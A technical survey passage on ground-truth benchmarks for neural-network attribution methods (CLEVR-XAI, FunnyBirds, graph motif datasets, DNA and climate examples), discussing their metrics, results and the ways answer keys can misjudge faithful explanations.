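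The EXACT platform is meant to make results on such datasets comparable. Researchers submit code for an attribution method, and the platform runs it, scores it with the same three measures as XAI-TRIS and places it on a leaderboard. Clark and colleagues tested their prototype on XAI-TRIS and planned to add the brain lesions and an earlier linear dataset. A shared leaderboard would stop researchers from choosing only the rival methods and metrics that suit them. But the platform's ground truth marks which features are related to the label, so a method that correctly reports a network's use of the background will rank lower.

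Domeniconi and colleagues use a similar answer key but make a stronger claim for it. The six classes in their dataset are filled and empty circles, squares and triangles. The shapes vary in colour, size, angle and position, and lie on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. All six classes share the same set of backgrounds, and the test images use different backgrounds from the training images. The networks were about 99% accurate. Domeniconi and colleagues conclude that the networks must rely on the shapes, and that any credit for the background is "definitely an error".

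They use the dataset mainly to test other metrics. For ten attribution methods on four networks, they measured how closely each heatmap matched the true shape, then checked how well each metric agreed with that measurement. Average drop, the score that Fake-CAM exploits, agreed least, and their own metric, ARCC, agreed most. ARCC combines the deletion test ROAD with a penalty for large highlighted areas and a check that the heatmap stays similar when the method runs again on the highlighted part of the image.

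Because no scene is more common in one class than in another, the design rules out the background as a shortcut, but not as a suppressor. A network may compare the inside of a circle with the scene around it to tell whether the circle is empty or filled, and it may need information about a crowd's appearance to find a small green triangle in it. High accuracy doesn't show whether the networks use the surroundings in these ways. If they do, scoring against the answer key penalises faithful heatmaps and any metric that rates them highly.

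Since the images are synthetic, this would be easy to check by placing the same shape on many different backgrounds and recording how much the network's output changes. If it hardly changes, the network relies little on the background, and the ground truth is valid for the network as well as for the data.

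## Rendered scenes and birds with removable parts

A graphics program draws a picture from a complete description of the scene. CLEVR-XAI uses that description to mark each object's pixels exactly, while FunnyBirds edits it to draw the same picture with one thing missing.

### Questions about coloured shapes

CLEVR is a set of computer-rendered scenes with questions about them, used to test visual reasoning. Each scene has 3 to 10 simple solids on a plain grey surface, and the solids come in eight colours, two sizes and two materials. Arras and colleagues rendered 10,000 new scenes for CLEVR-XAI. They then rendered each scene again with the lights off and a unique colour for every object, which showed exactly which pixels belonged to each one.

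Every question is also a small program. For "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the program starts with all the objects, keeps the tiny ones, then the cyan ones, then the spheres, checks that exactly one is left, and looks up its material. The pixels of that object form the answer mask. There are 39,761 simple questions of this kind.

Another 100,000 complex questions involve counting, comparisons or positions, and they have no single correct mask. One such question could be "How many shiny objects are the same size as the small brown sphere?" The strictest mask contains only the sphere, because it is the only object the question identifies individually. A wider mask adds the objects in the final count, and the widest includes every object the program selected at any step.

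Arras and colleagues score heatmaps by attribution share and by rank accuracy, the precision measure also used in XAI-TRIS. If the mask contains k pixels, rank accuracy is the fraction of the k top-scored pixels that lie inside it. Because rank accuracy uses only the order of the scores, a few extreme pixels outside the mask lower it less than they lower attribution share.

They tested ten methods, one of them in two versions, on a Relation Network. This network reduces the picture to a 7-by-7 grid, processes the cells in pairs together with the question, and chooses one of 28 answers. It answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. The table gives average results for simple questions that the network answered correctly.

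| Method | Share on the target object | Rank accuracy | Rank accuracy, targets over 1,000 pixels | Share on all objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Excitation Backprop (LRP with one rule throughout) | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
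| Guided Backpropagation × Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Deconvnet (an older relative of Guided Backpropagation) | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.32 |

The average target covers 428 of the 16,384 pixels, so a uniform heatmap would have a share of about 0.03 inside the target. Most methods do far better. The methods ranked in much the same order on complex questions, where LRP had a share of 0.82 even with the strictest mask.

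These scores show the methods at their best, because Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings by its score on the same simple questions. Integrated Gradients scores 0.71 with a grey baseline but 0.27 with the black one its inventors used. SmoothGrad scores at least 0.10 lower with its inventors' recommended settings, and LRP did very poorly with a different propagation rule. A user without ground truth could easily have picked any of these worse settings.

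One of the researchers, Wojciech Samek, also helped develop LRP. In an announcement from BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, Samek was "extremely happy" to find it among the best methods. The scenes and the code are public, so others can check the result.

### Conflicts with earlier rankings

Guided Backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM do much better here than the gradient and Grad-CAM, even though the first two failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation checks and the other two passed. The results also conflict with those of Hooker and colleagues, who found with ROAR that the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation were no better than a random ranking of pixels. Arras and colleagues suspect that the earlier tests, which alter the model or its inputs, are too far removed from the prediction that a heatmap is supposed to explain.

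I would not read the results for Guided Backpropagation as a flat contradiction, though.

An edge detector that treated all objects alike would give the target about a sixth of the credit assigned to objects, because the target makes up about a sixth of their combined area. Guided Backpropagation gives the target about four fifths (0.58 of 0.72). Its heatmaps therefore depend on the question, whereas an edge detector's output cannot.

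Grad-CAM ranks last largely because its heatmap is too coarse for small targets. Each of its 49 cells covers about 334 pixels, while the small targets average 189, so even a heatmap that highlighted only the correct cell would extend beyond the target. On targets of more than 1,000 pixels, its rank accuracy rises to 0.55, level with the gradient. The attribution share also puts Grad-CAM at a disadvantage, because the best way of merging colour channels for the other methods involved squaring the scores, and Grad-CAM has no channels to merge. If target pixels score 3 and an equal number of other pixels score 1, squaring raises the target's share from 75% to 90%.

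### Whether the network looks only at the named object

All this assumes that the network bases its answer on the target. Arras and colleagues tested this with questions about colour, since an object's colour is visible only on the object itself. If the network relied on other parts of the image for other kinds of question, the scores should be clearly higher for colour. But they hardly changed, with LRP going from 0.85 to 0.87 and Integrated Gradients from 0.71 to 0.70. Arras and colleagues conclude that the network mainly uses the target whatever the question.

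This test relies on the heatmaps that the benchmark is supposed to judge. It also doesn't show how the network finds the target. To answer a question about "the rubber ball", a network has to identify the ball, and it may do this partly by ruling out the other objects. The grey floor can also help, since its brightness carries information about the lighting, which would make it a suppressor variable. Arras and colleagues mention shadows, which lie outside the mask but can reveal an object's shape.

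The doubt matters more for some comparisons than for others. LRP puts 0.85 of its attribution on the target, 0.11 on other objects and 0.04 on the background, while Integrated Gradients puts 0.71, 0.26 and 0.03 on them. Integrated Gradients puts less on the target only because it puts more on other objects, so it could be the more faithful method if the network does use those objects. Deconvnet puts 0.71 on the background, which is much harder to defend.

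The mask can be wrong when the network answers incorrectly. When asked for the colour of a yellow rubber ball, the network answered "brown", and every method had a share of 0 on the ball. Arras and colleagues think the network relied on a small brown cylinder nearby, so the heatmaps were probably right despite disagreeing with the mask. They therefore left incorrect answers out of the scores.

### Birds with parts missing

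In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) avoid having to guess what the network uses. They designed 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 pairs of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings, and picked 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations as species. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images of these birds, with varying viewpoints, lighting and background objects. A human expert identified 97.4% of the test birds.

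For each test bird, the program draws five more pictures, each with one part missing. A part's importance is the drop in the network's raw score (logit) for the correct species when that part is missing. The program draws whatever was behind the missing part, so removing it doesn't leave a hole as a black patch would. The network was also trained on birds with missing parts. In half of the training images, Hesse and colleagues removed a random number of parts, from none to all five. They counted every species that fitted the remaining parts as equally correct.

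To compare a heatmap with these values, they add up its scores within each part. The single-deletion score then measures whether the heatmap and the removals rank the parts in the same order:

single deletion = ½ + ½ × (average rank correlation).

A score of 1 means identical rankings, and 0.5 means no correlation. Five other tests cover different properties:

- Do the parts that the explanation marks as important include enough to identify the species?
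- Does the network give the same answer when only those parts remain?
- Does its answer change when they are gone?
- Does the explanation leave out parts and background objects whose removal lowers the output by less than 5%?
- If the bird shares two parts with one other species and two different parts with another, does the heatmap for each species favour the right pair?

Hesse and colleagues call the last test target sensitivity, and guessing would score 0.5 on it. They evaluated 24 combinations of network and explanation method. These are some of the results for three standard networks, two convolutional (VGG16 and ResNet-50) and one transformer (ViT). The RISE method covers random areas of a picture many times and scores each pixel by the network's average output when that pixel is visible.

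| Method | Single deletion: VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT | Target sensitivity: VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| Gradient times input | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

Most methods were better at finding the important parts than at ranking them. On ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients' score of 0.59 corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.18. Grad-CAM, which came last on CLEVR-XAI, has the best single-deletion score on VGG16 but is close to chance on ResNet-50, so its result on one network would have been a poor predictor of its result on the other.

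BagNet, a network that examines small patches separately and adds up the evidence, had the best overall average, 0.90. LIME's average was only about 0.3, but that is weak evidence against the method. Hesse and colleagues used a version that marks pixels only as important or not, so it cannot rank parts, and they entered the two missing scores as zeros.

Summing scores within a part also favours large parts. A uniform heatmap would rank the parts by area, and could score above 0.5 if larger parts also tend to affect the network's output more. The published results don't include such a heatmap as a control.

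### A score that tripled

ProtoPNet, a network that classifies an image by comparing patches of it with patches from training images, had the worst single-deletion score in the study, 0.24. This implies that its explanations tended to rank the parts in reverse order of importance. Hesse and colleagues found a plausible reason, which is that 26.3% of the patches they examined did not touch any part of the bird.

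The cause was largely an error in the code. Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024), in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, report that fixing it raised the score to 0.75, about level with BagNet's 0.76. They also object that the benchmark turned ProtoPNet's explanations into part scores by drawing a box around each matching region, because some boxes covered almost the whole bird. Using the network's finer similarity maps instead raised the score further, to 0.83, higher than any in the original study. But the explanations then did worse on three of the tests of whether they include enough parts, because a box around the whole bird rarely leaves any out.

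### From birds to photographs

The same group later adapted the idea to ordinary photographs in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024). They first briefly fine-tuned the network on photographs, half of which had one random patch blanked out. They then divided each test photograph into 16 patches, blanked out one at a time and recorded how far the output fell. Fine-tuning barely changed ResNet-50's accuracy on intact photographs, from 76.1% to 76.9%, and the ranking of methods was almost the same whether they filled the patch with a constant, noise or a blur.

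The score here is the rank correlation. Among the general-purpose methods on ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients with a random baseline scored highest, at only 0.25. BagNet, which has explanations built in, scored 0.797. Hesse and colleagues take this as a reason to develop such networks, although BagNet's accuracy was lower, at 68.4%.

BagNet has an advantage in this test that has little to do with the quality of its heatmaps. Its output is a sum of separate contributions, so removing one lowers the total by exactly that contribution, which is also the Shapley value. In ResNet-50 the patches can interact, so sound definitions of importance may give different values. Some of the gap between 0.25 and 1 may come from those differences rather than from errors in the heatmaps.

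### Silhouettes, outlines and tables

In their 2026 framework, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extend removal to three other kinds of data.

The silhouette version of FunnyBirds shows each bird as a white shape on black. Some species differ only in colour, so their silhouettes are identical and 47 distinct species remain. Setting a part's pixels to black removes it. Unlike redrawing the bird without the part, this can leave a hole in the body where a wing overlapped it.

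For time series, they trace the silhouette's outline and record each point's distance from a fixed centre, which gives a sequence of up to 1,251 steps. They then remove a part from the picture and trace the outline again. The fixed centre is meant to keep the two sequences aligned, but it can't do so fully. If removing a long tail shortens the outline, every later point moves to an earlier step, and this shift may change the model's output.

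For tables, they use three features with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The label is positive if

0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6.

"Removing" a feature here means lowering it by one step.

The models' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1, were 0.89 for silhouettes, 0.63 for time series and 0.98 for tables. A score of 0.63 would be a serious problem for a test with planted watermarks, where only high accuracy shows that the network uses the watermark. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues rightly point out that a low score matters less here, because they measure importance on the model itself, including its mistakes.

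They compare each explanation with the measured importance using a similarity score, which adds up the overlap between the two distributions and is 1 for a perfect match.

| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT (passes differences from a baseline back through the network) | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
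| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| T-SHAP (SHAP for time series), better version | – | 0.424 | – |
| LORE (derives rules from similar inputs) | – | – | 0.784 |

On silhouettes, the methods have similar average scores, but individual scores vary widely. For the three gradient-based methods, the standard deviation is about 0.43, which is possible only if many scores are near 0 and many others near 1. The order of the methods reverses on a second measure, which tests whether important pixels outrank random ones. LIME gets 0.93 and KernelSHAP 0.85, while the gradient gets 0.50, no better than chance. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME and KernelSHAP first divide the picture into segments, which separates the bird from the background. The two methods can therefore find the bird without finding the right part of it.

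KernelSHAP probably collapsed on time series because it treated each of the many time steps as a separate feature, and changing a single step has little effect.

The gradient's near-perfect score on tables is almost guaranteed, because the ground truth is computed by lowering a feature by 0.01 and recording the change, which is a standard way to approximate a gradient. For an input with x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 0.2, the first feature contributes 0.5 to the sum above and the third contributes 0.039. But the sine curve is flat at x₁ = 1, so lowering x₁ by 0.01 reduces the sum by only 0.00006, compared with 0.0019 for x₃. If the network has learned this sum, the ground truth ranks x₃ as about 30 times as important as x₁. Integrated Gradients would favour x₁, and it scores worse because it measures each feature's contribution from a baseline of zero instead of the effect of a small change.

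### An answer key that is itself an attribution method

The same objection applies to removal in general. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 explanation methods, including SHAP, LIME and RISE, by how they remove features, which output they look at, and how they summarise the effects. One of the 26 is occlusion, or single-feature deletion, which *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) calls the simplest option. The ground truth in FunnyBirds is occlusion with a better way of removing parts, so a perfect score means agreement with occlusion.

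Methods that work by removal should then have an advantage, and there are some signs that they do. RISE is the only such method in the FunnyBirds table above. Averaged over the three networks, it has the highest single-deletion score, 0.69, but it scores far below Integrated Gradients on target sensitivity, with 0.73 against 0.94. On photographs, however, a gradient-based method came first. The time-series results can't show whether removal methods have an advantage, because all the methods tested there work by removal. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that RISE suits sequences because it directly measures the effect of masking a segment, but their ground truth also measures the effect of removing something.

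The tables suggest a more exact version of the objection, namely that a method does better when it makes the same kind of change that was used to produce the ground truth, whether that means removing a whole wing or shifting a value by a hundredth of a unit.

The comparison is still useful because it shows how well grey patches, blurs and gradients predict the effect of a clean removal. Users have to rely on these substitutes with real photographs, where nobody can take the wings off a bird and see what was behind them. The effect is also measured on the network itself, whereas the answer masks in CLEVR-XAI rest on an assumption about what the network uses. But it only shows what happens when a part is removed, which can be very misleading for redundant parts.

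### Two parts, either of which is enough

Suppose a network recognises a species by its beak or its tail, and either is enough:

| Parts present | Output |
|---|---|
| Beak and tail | 10 |
| Beak only | 10 |
| Tail only | 10 |
| Neither | 0 |

As with the OR formula in the discussion of deletion tests, removing one feature at a time gives attributions of (0, 0), even though the network uses only these two features. Shapley values give (5, 5).

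If the feet add another 2 to the output and the network ignores the eyes and wings, single removal gives 2 to the feet and 0 to everything else. The Shapley values are 5 for the beak, 5 for the tail, 2 for the feet and 0 for the rest. The rank correlation between the two lists is 0, so a heatmap that matched the Shapley values would get a single-deletion score of 0.5, the same as guessing. A heatmap that highlighted only the feet would get a perfect 1, even though removing the feet only lowers the output from 12 to 10, while removing both the beak and the tail lowers it to 2.

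Less extreme redundancy is normal in FunnyBirds. With 50 species drawn at random from 2,592 combinations, a bird that loses one part still matches only one species about 92% of the time. The training labels then include only that species, as they do for the complete bird. A network that had learned the task perfectly would be equally confident about both pictures. Its logit could still fall when a part was removed, but the ranking of the five parts by the size of that fall would depend on details that the task does not determine.

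Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that single deletion treats the network as if it processed each part separately, which need not be true. Their test of whether an explanation names enough parts handles redundancy better, because it accepts any set of parts that identifies the species. But if removing each part on its own lowers the output by less than 5%, their test for irrelevant parts counts all five as unimportant and penalises an explanation for naming them.

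Ordinary data can cause the same problem. Covert and colleagues compared ways of summarising the effects of removing features from a model that predicts income from census data. In their example of one person, removing features one at a time gave different results from Shapley values. They suspect this is because the output hardly changes when one feature is removed and most of the others are still present.

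This problem has a practical remedy for the birds. Five parts allow only 32 versions of each bird, and the program can draw them all. The networks were trained on birds with any number of parts missing, so all of these pictures would resemble their training data. Running a network on every version of the 500 test birds would take 16,000 predictions. Researchers could then compare SHAP with exact Shapley values for the parts, and occlusion with the effects of removing single parts. Photographs are harder, because 16 patches have 65,536 combinations and the networks in the 2024 study were trained with only one patch missing.

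## Molecules, DNA and climate fields with known rules

Removing a wing from a bird in an image requires a program that can redraw the scene. Ground truth is easier to produce in some sciences, where an explicit rule can set the label. If a molecule counts as positive whenever it contains a boron atom, a short program can label any number of real molecules and mark the boron in each. The rule gives ground truth about the data, but a network trained on those labels may still follow a different rule.

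### Houses attached to random graphs

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds. A graph neural network stores a list of numbers for each node and updates it several times using the lists of the node's neighbours. After three updates, a node's list can hold information from nodes up to three edges away. The network then classifies single nodes or the whole graph, and an attribution method scores the nodes or edges.

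*GNNExplainer* (2019) introduced an explanation method for such networks, along with test graphs that many later papers reused. The method adjusts a mask over the edges and node features until it finds a small subgraph that drives the prediction. BA-Shapes, one of the test datasets, attaches 80 "houses" to a random graph of 300 nodes. Each house is a square of four nodes with a fifth as the roof. The network must predict each node's role, and the correct explanation for a node in a house is that house. Tree-Cycles attaches 80 rings of six nodes to a binary tree, and Tree-Grid attaches 3-by-3 grids instead.

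Explanations that ignore the network do very well on these graphs. *GraphFramEx* (Amara, Ying and colleagues, 2022) found that personalised PageRank performed best on them. This method scores each part of the graph around a node by how often a random walk that keeps restarting at that node passes through it. *Distill n' Explain* (2023) reports that a simple baseline using the typical number of neighbours of motif nodes would have ranked first in the paper's own comparison for one type of network. A good score on these graphs is therefore weak evidence that a method has detected anything about the network, as is a good score on photographs when an edge detector can match it.

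### Solving the task without the motif

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, object that a faithful explanation can fail such tests. They describe several ways in which this, or a misleading pass, can happen:

- The network looks for evidence of one class and gives the other class as its default answer, so it never uses the second class's motif.
- Part of the motif is enough to decide, and the network ignores the rest.
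- A trivial explanation, such as the nearest nodes, matches the answer key whatever the network does.
- The network classifies poorly, so it may not have learned the rule at all.
- The network's architecture forces it to process nodes outside the motif.

They also reject deletion tests as a way out, because these miss redundant motifs, as with the OR formula earlier.

The dataset BA-2Motifs makes a good small example. Each graph has 25 nodes, of which 20 form a random tree with 19 edges. One more edge attaches a five-node motif, either a house or a ring, and the network has to say which. A ring has 5 edges and a house has 6, so the whole graph has 25 or 26. Since each edge has two ends, the average number of neighbours per node is 2 × 25/25 = 2 with a ring and 2 × 26/25 = 2.08 with a house. At least three rules classify every graph correctly:

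| What the network checks | Faithful explanation of a house graph | Faithful explanation of a ring graph |
|---|---|---|
| Both shapes | The house | The ring |
| The house, with "ring" as the default | The house | Nothing in the ring |
| The total number of edges | Edges all over the graph | Edges all over the graph |

The answer key is right only for the first rule, and perfect accuracy doesn't tell the three apart.

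Networks do learn the other rules. *DT+GNN* (Müller, Martinkus and colleagues, 2022), whose authors include two of the critics, builds a graph network out of decision trees so that anyone can read its rule. On BA-2Motifs, the network checks whether at least five nodes belong to a house and otherwise predicts "ring". On Tree-Cycles, it looks for nodes whose neighbours have exactly two neighbours. Such nodes are rare in the tree and common in the rings, so the network needs only part of each ring. It was still 100% accurate on both datasets.

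Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, found evidence of the edge-counting rule. They trained three types of network on BA-2Motifs, all with perfect accuracy, and scored their explanations against two answer keys. The first was the motif. The second was the set of nodes with more than three neighbours, which raise the average. Their score, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen node in the key ranks above a randomly chosen node outside it, so 0.5 is chance. These are the results for Integrated Gradients:

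| Network | Key: the motif | Key: well-connected nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Graph isomorphism network (GIN) | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Graph convolution | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Graph echo state network | 0.78 | 1.00 |

Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that the echo state network relies on the average number of neighbours and GIN on the motif. If so, Integrated Gradients would have scored poorly against the motif key even though it explained the echo state network correctly. The conclusion is plausible, but it depends on the same kind of explanation that the benchmark is meant to evaluate, and the graph convolution network scores well on both keys. A more direct check would be to add one edge to the tree in a ring graph. This raises the average to 2.08 without creating a house, so a network that counts edges should change its prediction.

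Laboratory labels cause further problems. Several papers tested whether explanations highlight the nitro group (one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms) in molecules that cause mutations. Müller and colleagues point out that researchers have confused two datasets, MUTAG and Mutagenicity. Every molecule in MUTAG has a nitro group, so the group cannot separate the classes, and a simple rule based on counting neighbours is 89% accurate. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks*, started with 4,337 molecules and kept only the 1,768 whose labels agreed with the presence or absence of a few known harmful groups, which removed the molecules with more complicated chemistry.

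### Closing off the alternatives

Zhou and colleagues scrambled the labels so that networks had to use a watermark. Designers of graph datasets have instead tried to choose examples on which the alternative rules fail.

*Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues, 2020) used real drug-like molecules. In one task, a molecule is positive if it contains both a fluoride and a carbonyl group (a carbon atom double-bonded to oxygen). The dataset has equal numbers of molecules with both groups, only the first, only the second, and neither, so a network that checks only for fluoride can reach at most 75% accuracy, the same as one that always predicts negative. The best tenth of the networks all exceeded 95%, so they must have used some evidence of both groups, though not necessarily every atom in them.

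Integrated Gradients and class activation mapping (CAM) matched the ground-truth attributions best. CAM works on networks whose last step adds up one contribution per node, and it uses those contributions as the scores. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues also noticed that agreement with the ground truth fell late in training, even when the networks' predictions got no worse. A result for one trained network may therefore not hold after a few hundred more training steps.

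Faber and colleagues proposed three datasets. No method mastered all three, according to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023). *Distill n' Explain* reports that FastDnX, a later method that explains a simplified copy of the network, reached 94.0% and 99.5% on two of them.

ShapeGGen, the generator in Agarwal and colleagues' GraphXAI library, is also meant to avoid these problems. Its standard dataset, SG-Base, is one graph of more than 10,000 nodes, built from 1,200 pieces that each contain a house-shaped motif. Every node has either one or two houses touching its immediate neighbourhood, and the network has to predict which. The accuracy score compares the top-ranked quarter of the nearby nodes with the ground-truth nodes, dividing the number of nodes in both sets by the number in at least one.

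This design still has some of the earlier problems. A network can still treat "one house" as the default. Four of each node's eleven features are also correlated with the label, so the network could partly rely on those instead of the houses. The key is too broad, because it marks house nodes up to three steps away, while the label depends only on houses that touch the immediate neighbourhood. A faithful explanation would leave out a more distant house and score lower as a result.

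B-XAIC uses simpler rules and checks the network more directly. Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025), in *B-XAIC Dataset*, took 50,000 molecules from ChEMBL, a public database, and set seven tasks:

- detecting boron
- detecting phosphorus
- detecting any of four halogens
- detecting indole, a six-atom ring fused to a five-atom ring that contains nitrogen
- detecting any of 480 patterns known to cause false alarms in drug screening
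- deciding whether there are more than four rings
- deciding whether any ring has more than six atoms

They tested 16 explanation methods, mainly on a GIN whose weighted F1 score was above 92% on every task. When a molecule contains the pattern, they use AUROC to score how well the explanation ranks its atoms. When it does not, they assume that all atoms matter equally, and an explanation passes if none of its scores is a statistical outlier. This second test addresses the default-class problem, since a method no longer has to find a motif that the network did not use.

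The table compares some of the results with those on SG-Base. SubgraphX uses Shapley values to search for influential subgraphs, and PGMExplainer fits a probabilistic model to the effects of disturbing nodes.

| Method | SG-Base: overlap with the key | B-XAIC: pattern present | B-XAIC: pattern absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SubgraphX | 0.324 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.222 | – | – |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.194 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
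| Gradient | 0.193 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Random nodes | 0.148 | – | – |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.142 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| PGMExplainer | 0.133 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.102 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

Three methods do worse than random on SG-Base, and one of them, Integrated Gradients, is among the best at finding patterns in B-XAIC. The faults in the SG-Base key and the different tasks and scores may each explain part of this. FastDnX, which did well on the two datasets from Faber and colleagues, gets only 0.69 when the pattern is present and 0.12 when it is absent.

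The absent-pattern scores call for caution, because a program that gave every atom the same score would get a perfect 1, and the assumption behind the test may be wrong for a particular network. To rule out indole, a network might rely more on a lone six-atom ring than on a side chain, and a faithful heatmap would then be uneven. Proszewska and colleagues note that a network's output can remain more sensitive to some atoms than to others when none is relevant. The gradient measures that sensitivity, so its low score of 0.51 does not clearly show that it is wrong.

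For the easiest tasks, there is good evidence that the network uses the marked atoms. When Proszewska and colleagues replaced those atoms with carbon and kept the original labels, the F1 score fell from 99.8% to 0 for boron and from 99.97% to 0.18% for halogens. A single boron atom has no redundant parts, so the ground-truth attribution for boron is about as certain as it can be with a trained network.

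For indole, the score fell from 99.3% to 8.6%. Eight of the nine atoms in indole's rings are already carbon, so the replacement changes only the nitrogen. The drop therefore shows that the network relies on the nitrogen, but not that it uses all eight carbons. For the drug-screening patterns, the score fell only to 40%, so the network could still recognise many of those molecules from other features.

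No method has consistently done best in larger comparisons either. In the studies that Chaszczewicz reviews, SubgraphX came first on ShapeGGen graphs, but gradient-based methods did better on three sets of molecules in the same study. Gradient-based methods also did best in an analysis of malware, while SubgraphX was clearly best on another group of real datasets. One team used its results to build a decision tree for choosing a method, but the best method on a new dataset was not among the tree's options.

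### Planted motifs in DNA

DNA is a sequence written in four letters, and many proteins that switch genes on or off bind to short patterns in it called motifs. Laboratory experiments can show that a protein binds somewhere in a stretch of DNA without showing which letters matter. A researcher can get around this by generating random sequences, planting a motif in half of them and training a network to tell the halves apart, with the planted letters serving as the ground truth for explanations of the network's output.

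Short motifs can also occur by chance, and the key can miss these copies. A random sequence of 1,000 letters has 995 places where a six-letter motif could start, and each matches with probability 1/4⁶, or 1 in 4,096. Sequences therefore contain about 0.24 accidental copies on average, and roughly a fifth contain at least one. Because accidental copies are identical to planted ones, the network responds to both and a faithful heatmap highlights both. The researcher has to find the accidental copies and either remove them or add them to the key.

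Realistic backgrounds make this harder. Real DNA contains binding sites of its own, and its letter frequencies vary between regions. If the positive sequences come from regions rich in G and C, a network can classify many of them by composition alone, just as it can classify the house graphs by counting edges. Planting motifs into the same set of backgrounds for both classes removes this shortcut. The surrounding letters can still act as suppressors, for example if the network uses them to estimate how likely a partial match is to occur by chance.

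The choice of baseline also affects the scores. Networks usually receive each letter as four numbers, one of which is 1 and the rest 0, so an all-zero baseline does not represent a DNA sequence. A shuffled copy of the input is more realistic, but if all four letters are equally common, it will match the original at about a quarter of the positions. Integrated Gradients multiplies by the difference between input and baseline, so those positions get a score of zero. In an eight-letter motif, two letters on average would be missing from the heatmap, even if the network's output depended on all eight. Averaging over many shuffled copies largely solves this.

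### Climate maps and exact sums

When the quantity to be predicted is a sum of separate contributions, we know how much each atom or letter should count, not just which ones matter. In another task, Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues had networks predict a measure of solubility calculated by adding a fixed weight for each type of atom, so each atom's correct score is its weight.

Mamalakis and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, apply the same idea to climate maps. Their target is a sum of separate functions, one for each grid cell:

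y = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + Cₙ(xₙ).

The value xᵢ in a cell could be its sea-surface temperature. Because no cell affects what another contributes, several definitions of attribution that disagreed about x₁ × x₂ now agree. Single-feature deletion, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value all give cell i a score of

Cᵢ(xᵢ) − Cᵢ(x′ᵢ),

where x′ᵢ is the baseline. For Integrated Gradients, this follows because the slope with respect to xᵢ depends only on xᵢ, so adding it up along the path gives the total change in Cᵢ.

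The gradient is only the slope at the end of the path, so it can be 0 for a cell that contributed a lot, as on the flat part of the sine curve in Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' tables. Mamalakis and colleagues conclude that the gradient and SmoothGrad may be suitable for estimating how sensitive the output is to each cell, which is different from how much the cell contributed.

The choice of baseline can reverse the ranking of cells even when the function is this simple. Take two cells that each add 0.1 to the target per degree:

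| Cell | Temperature | Usual temperature | Score with a baseline of 0 °C | Score with the usual temperature as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical | 28 °C | 27 °C | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| Polar | 2 °C | −1 °C | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The tropical cell gets 14 times as much credit as the polar one with the first baseline, but only a third as much with the second. Both columns are exact. The first explains why the output differs from its value on a map at 0 °C everywhere, and the second explains why it differs from its usual value. A climate scientist asking about an unusual season probably wants the second. A benchmark has to use the same baseline for the answer key and the methods, or a perfect method will score poorly.

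A related benchmark, *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), uses synthetic images of shapes to test convolutional networks. It also checks whether methods get the sign of each contribution right, which the attribution share does not measure. The network was slightly more than 99% accurate, so the paper argues that any mismatch with the ground truth should come mostly from the explanation method.

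High accuracy supports that argument less when features are strongly correlated, as temperatures in neighbouring grid cells often are. Suppose the target is x₁ + x₂, the sum of the temperatures in two cells, each with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.99. A model that uses only the first cell and outputs 1.99 × x₁ still explains 99.5% of the variance in the target. A faithful attribution gives all the credit to the first cell, so it disagrees with the answer key, which divides the credit between the two.

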